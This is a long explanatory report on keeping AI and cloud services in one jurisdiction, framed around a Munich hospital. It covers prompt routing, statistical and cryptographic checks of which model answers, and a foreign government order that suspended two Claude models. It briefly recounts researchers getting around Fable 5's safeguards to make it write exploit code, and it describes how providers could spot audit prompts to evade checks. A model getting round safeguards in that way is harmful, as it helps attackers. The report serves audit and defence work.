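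Worldwide routing also appeals to customers because AWS charges about 10% less for it and Microsoft offers new models through it first. When Microsoft released OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it announced worldwide and multi-country versions, so a hospital that requires processing in Germany may have to use an older model.

Some services send prompts abroad only when they are busy. With flex routing, Microsoft may process European customers' prompts to Copilot, its office assistant, in the United States, Canada or Australia at peak times. The aim is to ease a shortage of capacity in Europe, according to TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question*. Microsoft began switching it on by default on 17 April 2026, according to itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*. An administrator can switch it off, and Microsoft then promises to keep the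 processing inside its EU Data Boundary even at peak times. But a hospital that never checks the setting may have accepted the exception without knowing it.

An AI feature can also call another company's model. Copilot, for example, can use Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, a Microsoft subprocessor. So far, this processing has taken place outside the EU Data Boundary, and Microsoft has left Claude off by default in the EU. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) promised in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* to move the processing inside by the end of the year. Nine days later, Topedia Blog (2026) reported in *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would switch Claude on from 9 December for EU customers who had not made a choice. The move into the boundary could finish after 9 December,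 so the hospital should ask where Claude will process its prompts in the meantime.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that British customers get the same default on the same day, but that Anthropic processes their data in the United States. Anthropic's most advanced models stay off everywhere unless an administrator chooses them, and Anthropic itself stores their data, outside the customer's agreement with Microsoft.

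### What three providers promise

The terms for developers, who build their own software on the models, are easier to compare.

| Term | AWS Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest routing | Any commercial AWS region | Any Azure region | Anywhere |
| European routing | The regions listed in an EU "profile" | Nine countries in May 2026, including Norway and Switzerland | The EU |
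| Narrowest routing | One region, for some models | One region, for some models | One country for some models, the whole EU for others |
| Changes to the European list | None; AWS creates a new profile instead | Microsoft may add regions without notice | Not fixed in the same way |
| Stored data | In the region the customer calls, except prompts kept to detect abuse | In the chosen geography | In the chosen location |

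AWS's European terms are the easiest to put in a contract because the hospital can name a profile whose list of regions AWS undertakes not to change. Microsoft's zone already extends beyond the EU and can grow. AWS's rules on stored data have an exception that is easy to miss. If AWS keeps a prompt to look for abuse, it stores the prompt in the region that processed it, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*.

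An endpoint's name does not reliably show where processing happens. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns customers with residency requirements not to rely on a prefix such as "eu". According to Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed*, a request to the Frankfurt endpoint may stay in Germany or go elsewhere in the EU, depending on the model. Google Cloud also says that customers using its global endpoint "can't control or know" which region gets a request.

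Similarly, InfoQ (2026) reported in July that developers could use Claude through a Microsoft endpoint in Sweden, but only if their requests could be processed anywhere in the world. InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, refused to use the service for this reason.

### Holding the service to one region

The hospital can reduce these risks with its own settings and records:

1. **Choose the narrowest endpoint that offers the model.** On AWS, a command called GetInferenceProfile lists every region that a profile can use. The list can depend on where the request starts, so the hospital should run the command from each region it uses.
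2. **Block the others by policy.** If the hospital's AWS policy forbids any region on a profile's list, requests through that profile fail, which is safer than sending them abroad. Microsoft's sample policy blocks only one worldwide type, "Global Standard". The hospital should add the other worldwide types and the "Developer" type, which has no residency guarantee. Microsoft's "instant access" option can also use any region and needs no deployment, so a policy on deployments presumably won't stop it.
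3. **Check the office software separately.** Flex routing and Claude have their own switches in Copilot's settings.
4. **Record the region and model version with each answer.** AWS's log has a field for the region that processed the request. The hospital should ask the other providers for the same and keep a copy in Munich. An unexpected version may mean that the provider has updated the model, or that a government has ordered its withdrawal.
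5. **Test under load.** On a busy weekday morning, the hospital sends far more invented records than usual. A service confined to Frankfurt should start to slow down or refuse requests. If it never does, the hospital should ask where the extra capacity is.

A single load test may hit the hospital's own quota before it uses up the chip capacity in Frankfurt, so the hospital should also check the regions recorded at busy times over several months.

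These checks all rely on the provider's software to record the region truthfully. Network timing is little help because forwarding a prompt from Frankfurt to Virginia adds about 65 milliseconds, which is easy to hide in an answer that takes seconds to generate. Alpay and Alpay's timing fingerprint doesn't work on an AI endpoint, because customers would have to run their own program on the chip and the endpoint only returns text.

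The text does contain a faint clue, because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses these differences to identify the type of hardware and the software from prompts and answers alone. If the answers on Monday mornings came from a different type of GPU, the hospital would have a reason to ask about overflow. But this method could not distinguish a GPU in Frankfurt from an identical one in Virginia.

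### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, or by quantising the right one, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. A local provider with few chips may be especially tempted to do this, because it can't send excess requests abroad. The hospital chose its model after testing it on medical text, so an undisclosed change could affect the summaries.

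Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical problem. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. It then counts, for each pair of answers to a prompt, how many positions have the same token (a word or part of a word), and calculates:

difference = similarity among trusted answers + similarity among the provider's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

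All three similarities are averages. If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The customer shuffles the answers between the groups and recalculates the result many times to find out how large a difference could arise by chance.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a hidden watermark, at a 5% false alarm rate. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at under a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from the published model's. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and anyone can repeat the test with the published code.

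A failed test doesn't prove fraud, since a software bug can also change the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers, notes that a pass doesn't prove honesty either. The provider might use the right model only for the tested prompts.

Later methods address providers that substitute the model for only some requests, which an average over the whole batch can miss. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the promised model, because occasional substitution produces a few outliers, while harmless differences in settings shift all the answers a little. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change of settings on the same model 8% of the time. Quantisation was harder to judge. Visible text alone distinguished two precision levels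 perfectly for one model, but did only moderately better than guessing for another.

Vendors don't release copies of closed models, so there is no trusted copy to test against. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller with the vendor's official service. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons, though so few comparisons can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 17%. The hospital can check Claude this way with invented prompts, so no patient data needs to leave Germany. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) checks for substitution using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services return.

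### Replaying an answer

If the hospital has its own copy of the model, it can check particular answers directly. Running the prompt again and comparing the text doesn't work well, because rounding errors vary with the order of the calculations, which depends on how many other requests the server is handling. In one experiment, a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

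Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, allow for the rounding. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the highest. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed can generate them again. The check then goes like this:

1. The hospital sends its prompt with a seed, and the provider returns an answer.
2. The hospital feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model. This is several times faster than writing an answer.
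3. For each token, it adds the same random numbers to the scores and finds its own top choice.
4. It subtracts the score of the provider's token from the top score. The result is zero if the two tokens match.
5. It averages these gaps and compares the average with those from honest machines.

Suppose the hospital's copy scores "stable" at 9.1, "improving" at 9.0 and "critical" at 6.0. If the provider's summary has "improving", the gap from "stable" is 0.1, which rounding could easily cause. If the summary has "critical", the gap is 3.1, and rounding is a poor explanation.

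Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on about a million tokens for each set-up and measured the method's performance at a false alarm rate of 1%. When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could identify 4-bit quantisation, a drastic reduction in precision, almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about the length of a short discharge letter. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers mixed honest results from several types of GPU, the method could not reliably detect a slight change in the randomness setting for the largest model.

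A second version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, but the provider must send a compressed record of the model's internal values. The record shows that the right model processed the text, but not that this model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating would save a provider nothing, because it would still have to run the right model. However, their own figures suggest that it could save money, because processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing it. A provider could write the text with a cheap model and then run it through the right one.

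Both versions need the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so a customer can't use either version on Claude or GPT. The main version also needs a provider that accepts the customer's seed. Without a seed, the hospital can ask for answers with the randomness turned off, but a provider could use the right model only for those requests.

*Vosti* (2026) addresses the rounding itself, describing a system that gives bit-for-bit identical results however the server groups its requests. The hospital could then replay an answer on the same set-up and expect an exact match. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a trusted copy, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model.

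### Attested services and public logs

Replaying an answer can't show where the model ran, because the right model gives the same answers in Virginia. An attested AI service can provide stronger evidence of which model is answering and help show where it is located. It runs the model in a confidential virtual machine, with the GPU in confidential mode, and gives the customer a quote to check. The GPU's report doesn't identify the model, so the software in the virtual machine has to hash the weights as it loads them and record the hash in a runtime register. The hospital compares that hash with the one the model's vendor published.

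The same arrangement can protect a vendor's secret model and a customer's data at once:

1. The vendor gives the operator the weights in encrypted form.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the vendor checks its quote and releases the key only to software that can't export the weights.
3. The hospital checks the quote too, and encrypts its prompt so that only this virtual machine can read it. The software must not store prompts or send them to the vendor.

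The operator handles only encrypted weights and encrypted prompts. The vendor and the hospital have to approve the same software, so both need to read its code or trust someone who has. The weights can stay secret because the code around the model controls where data go. If the model can search the web, though, that code also has to keep patient details out of its searches.

Most customers can't inspect each new version of the software. In a service with a public log, the operator publishes the hash of every version in a list that it can add to but not edit, and the customer's software won't send a prompt to a machine running software whose hash isn't on the list. Apple announced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose software appears in the log, and Apple releases the software for outside researchers to examine.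 Apple also makes the chips and runs the servers, so users still have to trust its hardware.

A log protects customers only if somebody reads the published software. For location, the hospital still needs the auditor's list of servers in Frankfurt.

### How many checks are enough

Some checks, such as replaying an answer, are too expensive to do every time, so the hospital has to choose a sample. Suppose a share p of requests goes to the wrong region or the wrong model, and each check is decisive, meaning that it always detects a misrouted request. The chance that n random checks catch at least one is

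1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of requests are misrouted, each check has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 59 checks in a row find nothing is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%, so 59 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one misrouted request.

| Share misrouted | Chance that a check detects a misrouted request | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 5% | 50% | 119 |
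| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 10% | 1% | About 3,000 |

The last row comes from *IMMACULATE* (2026), which shows that a very weak check can work if a customer repeats it often enough. The number of checks doesn't depend on total traffic, so 59 are enough whether a hospital sends a thousand prompts a day or a million. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to cryptographic proofs. Each audit examines three of the 161 parts of a calculation, so it takes 160 audits to have a 95% chance of finding one bad part. The same fault must persist across all those audits, because a request that the provider alters only once gets one chance of detection.

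The checks also have to be made at random times. If all the misrouting happens on weekday mornings, 59 checks at night will find none of it. After 59 clean checks, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of its prompts were misrouted, but at a thousand prompts a day, a 4% rate would still affect 40 patients' records daily.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If an honest provider fails each check 1% of the time, 59 checks have a 45% chance of producing at least one. The hospital should follow up an alarm with a longer test before it accuses the provider.

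### When the provider recognises the test

The calculation fails if the provider can tell which requests are tests. If it spots 80% of them and routes those correctly, only 1% of the hospital's checks are misrouted instead of 5%, and the hospital needs 299 checks instead of 59. If the provider spots all of them, no number of checks will detect the misrouting.

Test prompts often look different from genuine requests. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) examined five methods that use prompts designed to react strongly to small changes in a model. A provider could filter out these prompts because they looked unusual, and all five methods then lost their advantage over genuine requests. Disguising the prompts made them less sensitive or harder to generate. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses everyday questions with one-token answers, which are harder to single out. But an account that asks the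 same question hundreds of times could still attract attention, so the hospital should mix its tests into its normal traffic.

Choosing the sample after the provider has answered is safer. With each answer, the provider sends a hash of its record of the calculation, which commits it to that record. The hospital then picks answers at random and asks for the records behind them. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proves that this order guarantees a minimum chance of detecting a false record, even if the provider knows how the customer chooses its checks. The minimum is lower for parts of the calculation that the customer rarely checks, and a provider could still gain by cheating there, so the hospital should check every part reasonably often. The hospital can also replay ordinary answers this way, if the provider accepts seeds. The prompts for those answers contain real patient data, so the trusted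 copy should run in Munich.

The provider can also recognize a location test if the hospital requests a quote only when testing. It can then send that prompt to Frankfurt and the rest to Virginia. The hospital's software should therefore demand a quote on every connection and encrypt each prompt so that only the machine that produced the quote can decrypt it.

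## Testing whether a service can be shut off from abroad

A service can pass every check on its location, software and AI model and still stop working if someone abroad withdraws something it needs. The hospital in Munich can test for this, but the right test depends on how the service would stop.

### Five ways to stop a service

| How the service stops | Who can cause it | Warning | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
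| Account suspension | The operator, under its own terms or under pressure | Possibly none | List who can disable the hospital's accounts |
| Government order | A foreign state, acting through the supplier | Hours | Switch to a reserve service for a day |
| Withdrawn updates | The maker of the software | The service gets less secure over months | Ask the operator's local staff to write and install a patch |
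| Expired licence or certificate | Nobody has to act | An expiry date that the operator can look up | Disconnect test that runs past the date |
| Lost identity or control system | Whoever runs the system, or a cable fault | None | Disconnect test |

These overlap, since a supplier usually obeys a government order by suspending accounts or withholding licences.

An operator can also suspend an account without any order, by enforcing its own terms. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services (Microsoft, 2025). It had found evidence supporting parts of a report in The Guardian, including on the ministry's storage in the Netherlands, and said it did not want its services used for mass surveillance of civilians. The hospital should therefore read the suspension clause in its contract.

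### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two AI models. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday in Washington (11:21 pm in Munich), Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to immediately suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models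 kept working.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws, and that every other model it tested could write the same code.

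Customers were not involved in this dispute and had no time to prepare for its outcome. The models had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have depended on them. An order against a model that doctors had used for a year would do far more harm.

A hospital in Munich would have lost access even if the shutdown had not been worldwide. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, American customers would have kept their access, but German ones would still have lost it. An endpoint in Frankfurt would not have helped, because the order depended on who the users were, not where the service ran.

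### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires, and had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so a European customer can't read the order that stops its service.

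The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

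It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and the user receives only text. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. However, Rozenshtein points out that the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include some of a model's answers about cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign access also requires the government to show that the model's safeguards don't work.

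A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Legal weaknesses in an order therefore give a buyer little protection, since a company has to obey the order while challenging it.

Microsoft's promise to European customers has the same gap. In April 2025 the company said that it would "vigorously" contest any order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, and that it would put continuity arrangements in place if it was losing (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*). The June letter took effect before any court could look at it, so continuity arrangements have to be ready before an order comes.

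### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. It started with its own platforms, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* also reports, and promised to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as quickly as possible. A hospital that bought the model through one of those clouds may have waited longer.

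The restored service was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 now passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. A hospital that compared answers from before and after the suspension might have found a change, but Anthropic had announced it.

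Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models and more joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That may concern European buyers.

### The European reaction

Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, a Computer Weekly article published the day after access returned, linked the shutdown to a "wave of sovereign-tech measures" in the EU and the UK. The timing doesn't support simple cause and effect, because the Commission had proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act nine days before the letter. In October, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, made the weaker claim that the brief shutdown had fed an appetite for AI sovereignty.

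The suspension also weakened a common argument that allies need not worry about being cut off. In February 2026, Hugh Milward of Microsoft told British MPs that "the infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels", and that the United States had very little reason to cut off an ally that buys its technology (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Four months later, the United States cut off its allies' access to two products, although the data centres had not moved. Commercial interest didn't prevent the suspension, but it probably did help to end it. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that both sides wanted a quick settlement.

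The hospital can prepare by keeping a reserve model whose weights it has already downloaded. If it keeps a copy of an open model in Munich to check a provider's answers, that copy can also serve as the reserve, although a machine bought for spot checks may be too slow for a full day's work. To test the reserve, the hospital should block its main AI service for one ordinary weekday and count how many summaries the reserve finishes and how many the doctors have to correct. Another model from the same vendor would have worked in June, but it is a weaker reserve because the next order could cover every model the vendor sells.

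### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report from May, cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

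Microsoft denies that it stopped serving the International Criminal Court. In a statement to Danish media, it said it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", without specifying who disconnected the official. Brad Smith, the company's president, repeated the denial in June 2025 but wouldn't describe the circumstances, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

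Milward was more definite when he spoke to the MPs in February 2026, saying that the decision was the court's and that the court controls its users' accounts just as Parliament's IT department does. But when one MP said that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and so Khan lost access, Milward began his answer with "We did". He may have meant only that Microsoft had followed the sanctions.

Both accounts could be largely true. Microsoft could have warned the court that it would have to act against a sanctioned person, and a court administrator could then have disabled the account to protect everyone else's. An administrator's log should show who disabled it, but Microsoft cites customer confidentiality. heise also relays a report that Microsoft's lawyers have since found a way to comply with sanctions without closing accounts, by treating the company as a technical platform whose customers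 decide who may use it. The pressure to cut off a sanctioned person would then fall on the customer.

Later events now matter more to a buyer than the dispute. In 2026 the United States sanctioned the court as an institution, which its member states regretted in the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*. Microsoft stopped working with the court that September because of the sanctions, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had also given up its contracts with the court. Russian outlets have a motive to welcome this story because the court has issued a warrant for Russia's president.

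If the report is right, European ownership didn't protect the court's service. ProcoliX's machines presumably still worked, but the company feared American sanctions. Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) about the court's departure from American technology, suggested that Washington may regard the court as an "institutional pilot". A Munich hospital is a much less likely target, but a public body that might one day annoy Washington should ask its provider, wherever the provider is based, what it would do if the body appeared on a sanctions list.

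### How to run a disconnect test

In a disconnect test, the operator deliberately cuts a service's links to outside systems to see whether it keeps working. The hospital should start with a copy of its system that contains only invented patient records, so that a failure can't harm anyone.

1. **List the dependencies.** The operator lists every outside system that the service contacts, including those of its subcontractors, with the reason for each. C3A, the BSI's catalogue, helps here because it requires a list of all software components and their countries of origin, according to the security company Link11. The operator also records the service's outgoing connections for a month. Any connection that isn't on the list needs an explanation.
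2. **Write down the expiry times.** Programs often keep local copies of what they fetch from outside, such as a licence or a credential (a digital pass that lets one program use another). For each copy, the operator notes how long it lasts and what should happen when it runs out.
3. **Cut the links.** The operator blocks traffic in both directions, including private lines to its other regions, remote connections for staff, and lookups of internet addresses. The hospital's own connection stays open. An auditor checks from inside the service that the outside really is unreachable.
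4. **Use the service.** Staff sign in, including one new employee whom the system has never seen. They start extra servers, restart old ones, open files whose keys nobody has used recently, restore a backup, and check that all of this appears in the log.
5. **Wait.** The links stay cut until the longest expiry time on the list has passed.
6. **Reconnect.** The auditor records what the service sends out as soon as it can, since logs that piled up during the test may contain personal data.

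The restarts in step 4 matter because many programs check a licence or fetch a key only when they start. A server that has run for a year may keep working throughout a test and then fail to restart after a power cut.

The test can also miss a foreign dependency if the hospital's own internet connection stays open. Suppose the sign-in page loads a program from a server in Oregon. The doctor's browser fetches it over the hospital's connection, which the operator's block doesn't cover, so the page keeps working. The hospital should therefore block its test computers from reaching anything except the service.

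### Why an hour is too short

Suppose the hospital's records service in Frankfurt has moved most of its systems to Germany but still depends on four things from abroad. The figures here are invented.

| Dependency | Lasts | Renewal | Time left when the links are cut | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators' sign-in credentials | 12 hours | Every hour | 11 to 12 hours | Adding servers and changing permissions |
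| Local space for logs | 6 days | The service sends logs abroad continuously | 6 days | New log entries |
| Database licence | 30 days | Every day | 29 to 30 days | The patient database |
| Certificates that servers use to recognise each other | 90 days | When 30 days remain | 30 to 90 days | All traffic between servers |

A one-hour test finds no problems because nothing expires for 11 hours. The operator can truthfully report that sign-in, scaling, keys and logging all worked. A 24-hour test shows that administrators lose control of the service, and a one-week test also shows that the service stops keeping logs. Doctors would not notice a problem until the end of the month, when the database licence would expire and nobody could open patient records.

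If something lasts for a period L and the service renews it every R, the time left when the links are cut is between L − R and L. That range is narrow for the licence but 60 days wide for the certificates, so a 31-day test would detect their expiry only if the links were cut on the last day before a renewal, a chance of about one in 60. The operator could fix the licence, pass a second 31-day test, and still have a service that would stop within three months of being cut off.

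If the operator knows the test date, it can also improve its result without fixing anything, by renewing everything the night before so that every copy has as long as possible to run. The hospital should choose the date itself and give no notice when testing the duplicate.

Few hospitals want to wait 90 days for a result, so the operator can set all the clocks on a disconnected duplicate forward by 31 days, restart the machines, and then repeat this with 91 days. Anything that can't renew itself from a source in Germany fails the same day. Changing the clocks doesn't fill the log storage, so the operator also has to generate a week's worth of log entries. The duplicate may have a different licence from the live service, such as a test licence that never expires. Once the duplicate passes, the hospital should therefore compare the expiry dates on both and cut the live service's links for a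 few hours on a quiet night.

If the hospital uses confidential virtual machines, Intel's lists of patch levels belong in the table too, with their 30-day expiry.

### The annual test in C3A

C3A makes disconnection an auditable requirement. According to arc42, criterion SOV-4-09-C requires the service to keep running when the provider cuts its network connections outside the EU, except for customers' connections. Availability, integrity, authenticity and confidentiality must not suffer. The provider must document its disconnection procedure, test it at least once a year and record the results, heise online reports. An additional criterion, SOV-4-09-AC, requires the provider to show its documentation to the responsible IT security authorities on request.

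This is a good basis for a contract, but the hospital should add three things. First, neither summary mentions a minimum duration, so the contract should say that the test runs past the longest expiry time. Second, under the additional criterion the documentation goes to the authorities, so the hospital should ask for its own copy, including the list of dependencies. Third, the criterion concerns connections outside the EU, so a licence server in Dublin that belongs to an American parent could stay connected throughout the test, even though the parent could switch it off. The test should cut the links to every system that a foreign company controls, wherever the system is.

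C3A also covers war. If Germany declares a state of defence, the federal government must be able to take over the service, and the provider must supply the staff and equipment to run it.

A disconnect test, however long it runs, simulates only silence from abroad. A foreign parent could also send a command before anyone cuts the links, such as an instruction to delete accounts or install a damaging update. Somebody in Germany therefore needs the authority to cut the links at any hour. The hospital can ask for a drill that starts late on a Friday night, as the June letter did, and measure how long it takes to reach that person.

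The test shows that the service can run, but not that the operator would be willing to run it. The Commerce letter required a licence even for transfers within a country, so a similar order on cloud software might reach a European subsidiary that already had its own copy. The subsidiary's managers would then have to choose between serving their customers and protecting their parent company's legal position. A contract can require them to keep the service running, but only an actual order would show whether they would do so.

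### Running without updates

A service that survives disconnection still needs updates, or attackers will eventually find flaws that nobody has fixed. SEAL-2, the minimum level in the Commission's tender, allows updates to end after a break with the supplier. SEAL-3 should make a service much less dependent on a foreign company for patches, but its general definition doesn't specify how long the provider must be able to manage alone, so a buyer should ask for a number of months.

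Just after mentioning AWS's European Sovereign Cloud as an example, Caspers of the BSI told heise that operators won't be able to run such offerings "completely decoupled for years to come". In translation, the remark could mean that full decoupling is still years away, or that a decoupled service couldn't last for years. Either reading is evidence against the service being permanently independent, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that AWS's European cloud can run indefinitely without contact with other regions, unless "run" means only that the machines stay on. Google's 12-month limit for its partner-run cloud seems more realistic.

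C3A requires a daily backup of the source code, but the backup doesn't show that anyone in Europe can use the code. The hospital's auditor could pick a minor flaw that the foreign developers have already fixed and ask the operator's European staff to fix it on the duplicate, from the stored code and without help. If that takes three weeks, the hospital has a rough idea of how long it would be exposed to a serious flaw.

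### Disconnected products

Some products can run without outside links, which avoids the problem of cutting them. Microsoft's Azure Local runs Azure services on a customer's own servers. In February, Milward told the MPs that it could run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload", which is much less than running a full cloud indefinitely. Microsoft expanded the range on 20 October 2026. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) lists disconnected operation, AI models and developer tools that run locally, and oversight by European operators. A hospital could now run its summaries on its own premises with no outside connection, so an order like the one in June would not stop a model that was already installed.

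Frontier Research points out that operational control does not make a customer independent of the supplier. The hospital would control when the system runs, but Microsoft would still write the software, issue the licences and supply new models. A disconnected system can also expire. If it needs a new licence file every year, which a technician carries in on a USB stick, the supplier can stop the system by not sending the file.

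Before buying, the hospital can set the clocks on a demonstration machine forward two years and restart it. It should ask what the machine does when the licence runs out, such as whether it only shows a warning or stops opening the database. It should also ask for a licence that never expires for the version it has installed, even if later versions cost extra. If it expects to lose four disks a year and wants to survive two years without deliveries, it should keep at least eight spares, and a few more in case more fail than expected. None of these steps would reveal a hidden off switch inside the processors, which some governments have alleged and which needs different checks.

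## Applying the same checks to international AI agreements

Governments may one day agree to limit the AI models they train, or to test the most powerful ones before release. If only one state kept such an agreement, it could fall behind its rivals, so each side would want proof that the other was keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines how states could get that proof without exposing their models, data or code to theft.

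### What inspectors would need to know

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every data centre that holds more than 1,000 AI chips. They also agree not to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations unless the other side's experts can test it, and to deploy only the version that passed the tests. The checks for sovereign clouds offer a starting point for verifying all three commitments.

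| What to verify | Tool from the cloud | Why it is harder between states |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large stocks of chips are | Timed replies signed by the chip, and an auditor's list of processors | A chip that the state never declared doesn't answer |
| Whether the chips train a model above the limit | Attestation of the software that runs on them | The state can open the machines and tamper with them |
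| Which model the state deploys | A hash of the weights in the quote, or replayed answers | The state won't give its rival a copy of the weights |

A site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful calculations a second, would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach a training limit of 10^26 calculations. Inspectors who know the number of chips therefore don't have to monitor everything the site does. If the state can account for all but 40 days of the site's year, the unexplained time is enough for only about a third of a forbidden run.

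That reasoning fails if the state has other chips. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the state described its declared work truthfully, and rule out undeclared work, which could take place in spare hours at a known data centre or at a hidden one.

### When the state owns the building

The hospital in Munich checks a company that would lose customers if it were caught cheating. Data Center Execution Assurance, by Rezabek and colleagues, relies on that motive, but inspectors can't assume that a state has a similar reason to be honest. The state owns the building, pays the guards, may gain a great deal by cheating, and can certify whatever it likes about its own machines.

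A state's technicians can also open the AI chips it holds. Academic researchers extracted signing keys from server processors on a small budget, so a state could presumably extract one from an AI chip. It could then put the key on an ordinary computer in the declared building, which would answer the inspectors' timed challenges quickly and with valid signatures while the chip trained a forbidden model elsewhere.

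The checks also depend on trust in the chip's maker. The hospital accepts a certificate from Intel or Nvidia because it has no quarrel with either company. China would hardly accept Nvidia's word about an American data centre, and the United States wouldn't accept Huawei's about a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any check that relies on features inside the chip.

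A hospital that catches its operator cheating can sue or leave, but a state that fears exposure can turn inspectors away. The agreement can address this by counting a refusal as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where other states can presume that an uncooperative government is hiding something.

### Six layers of evidence

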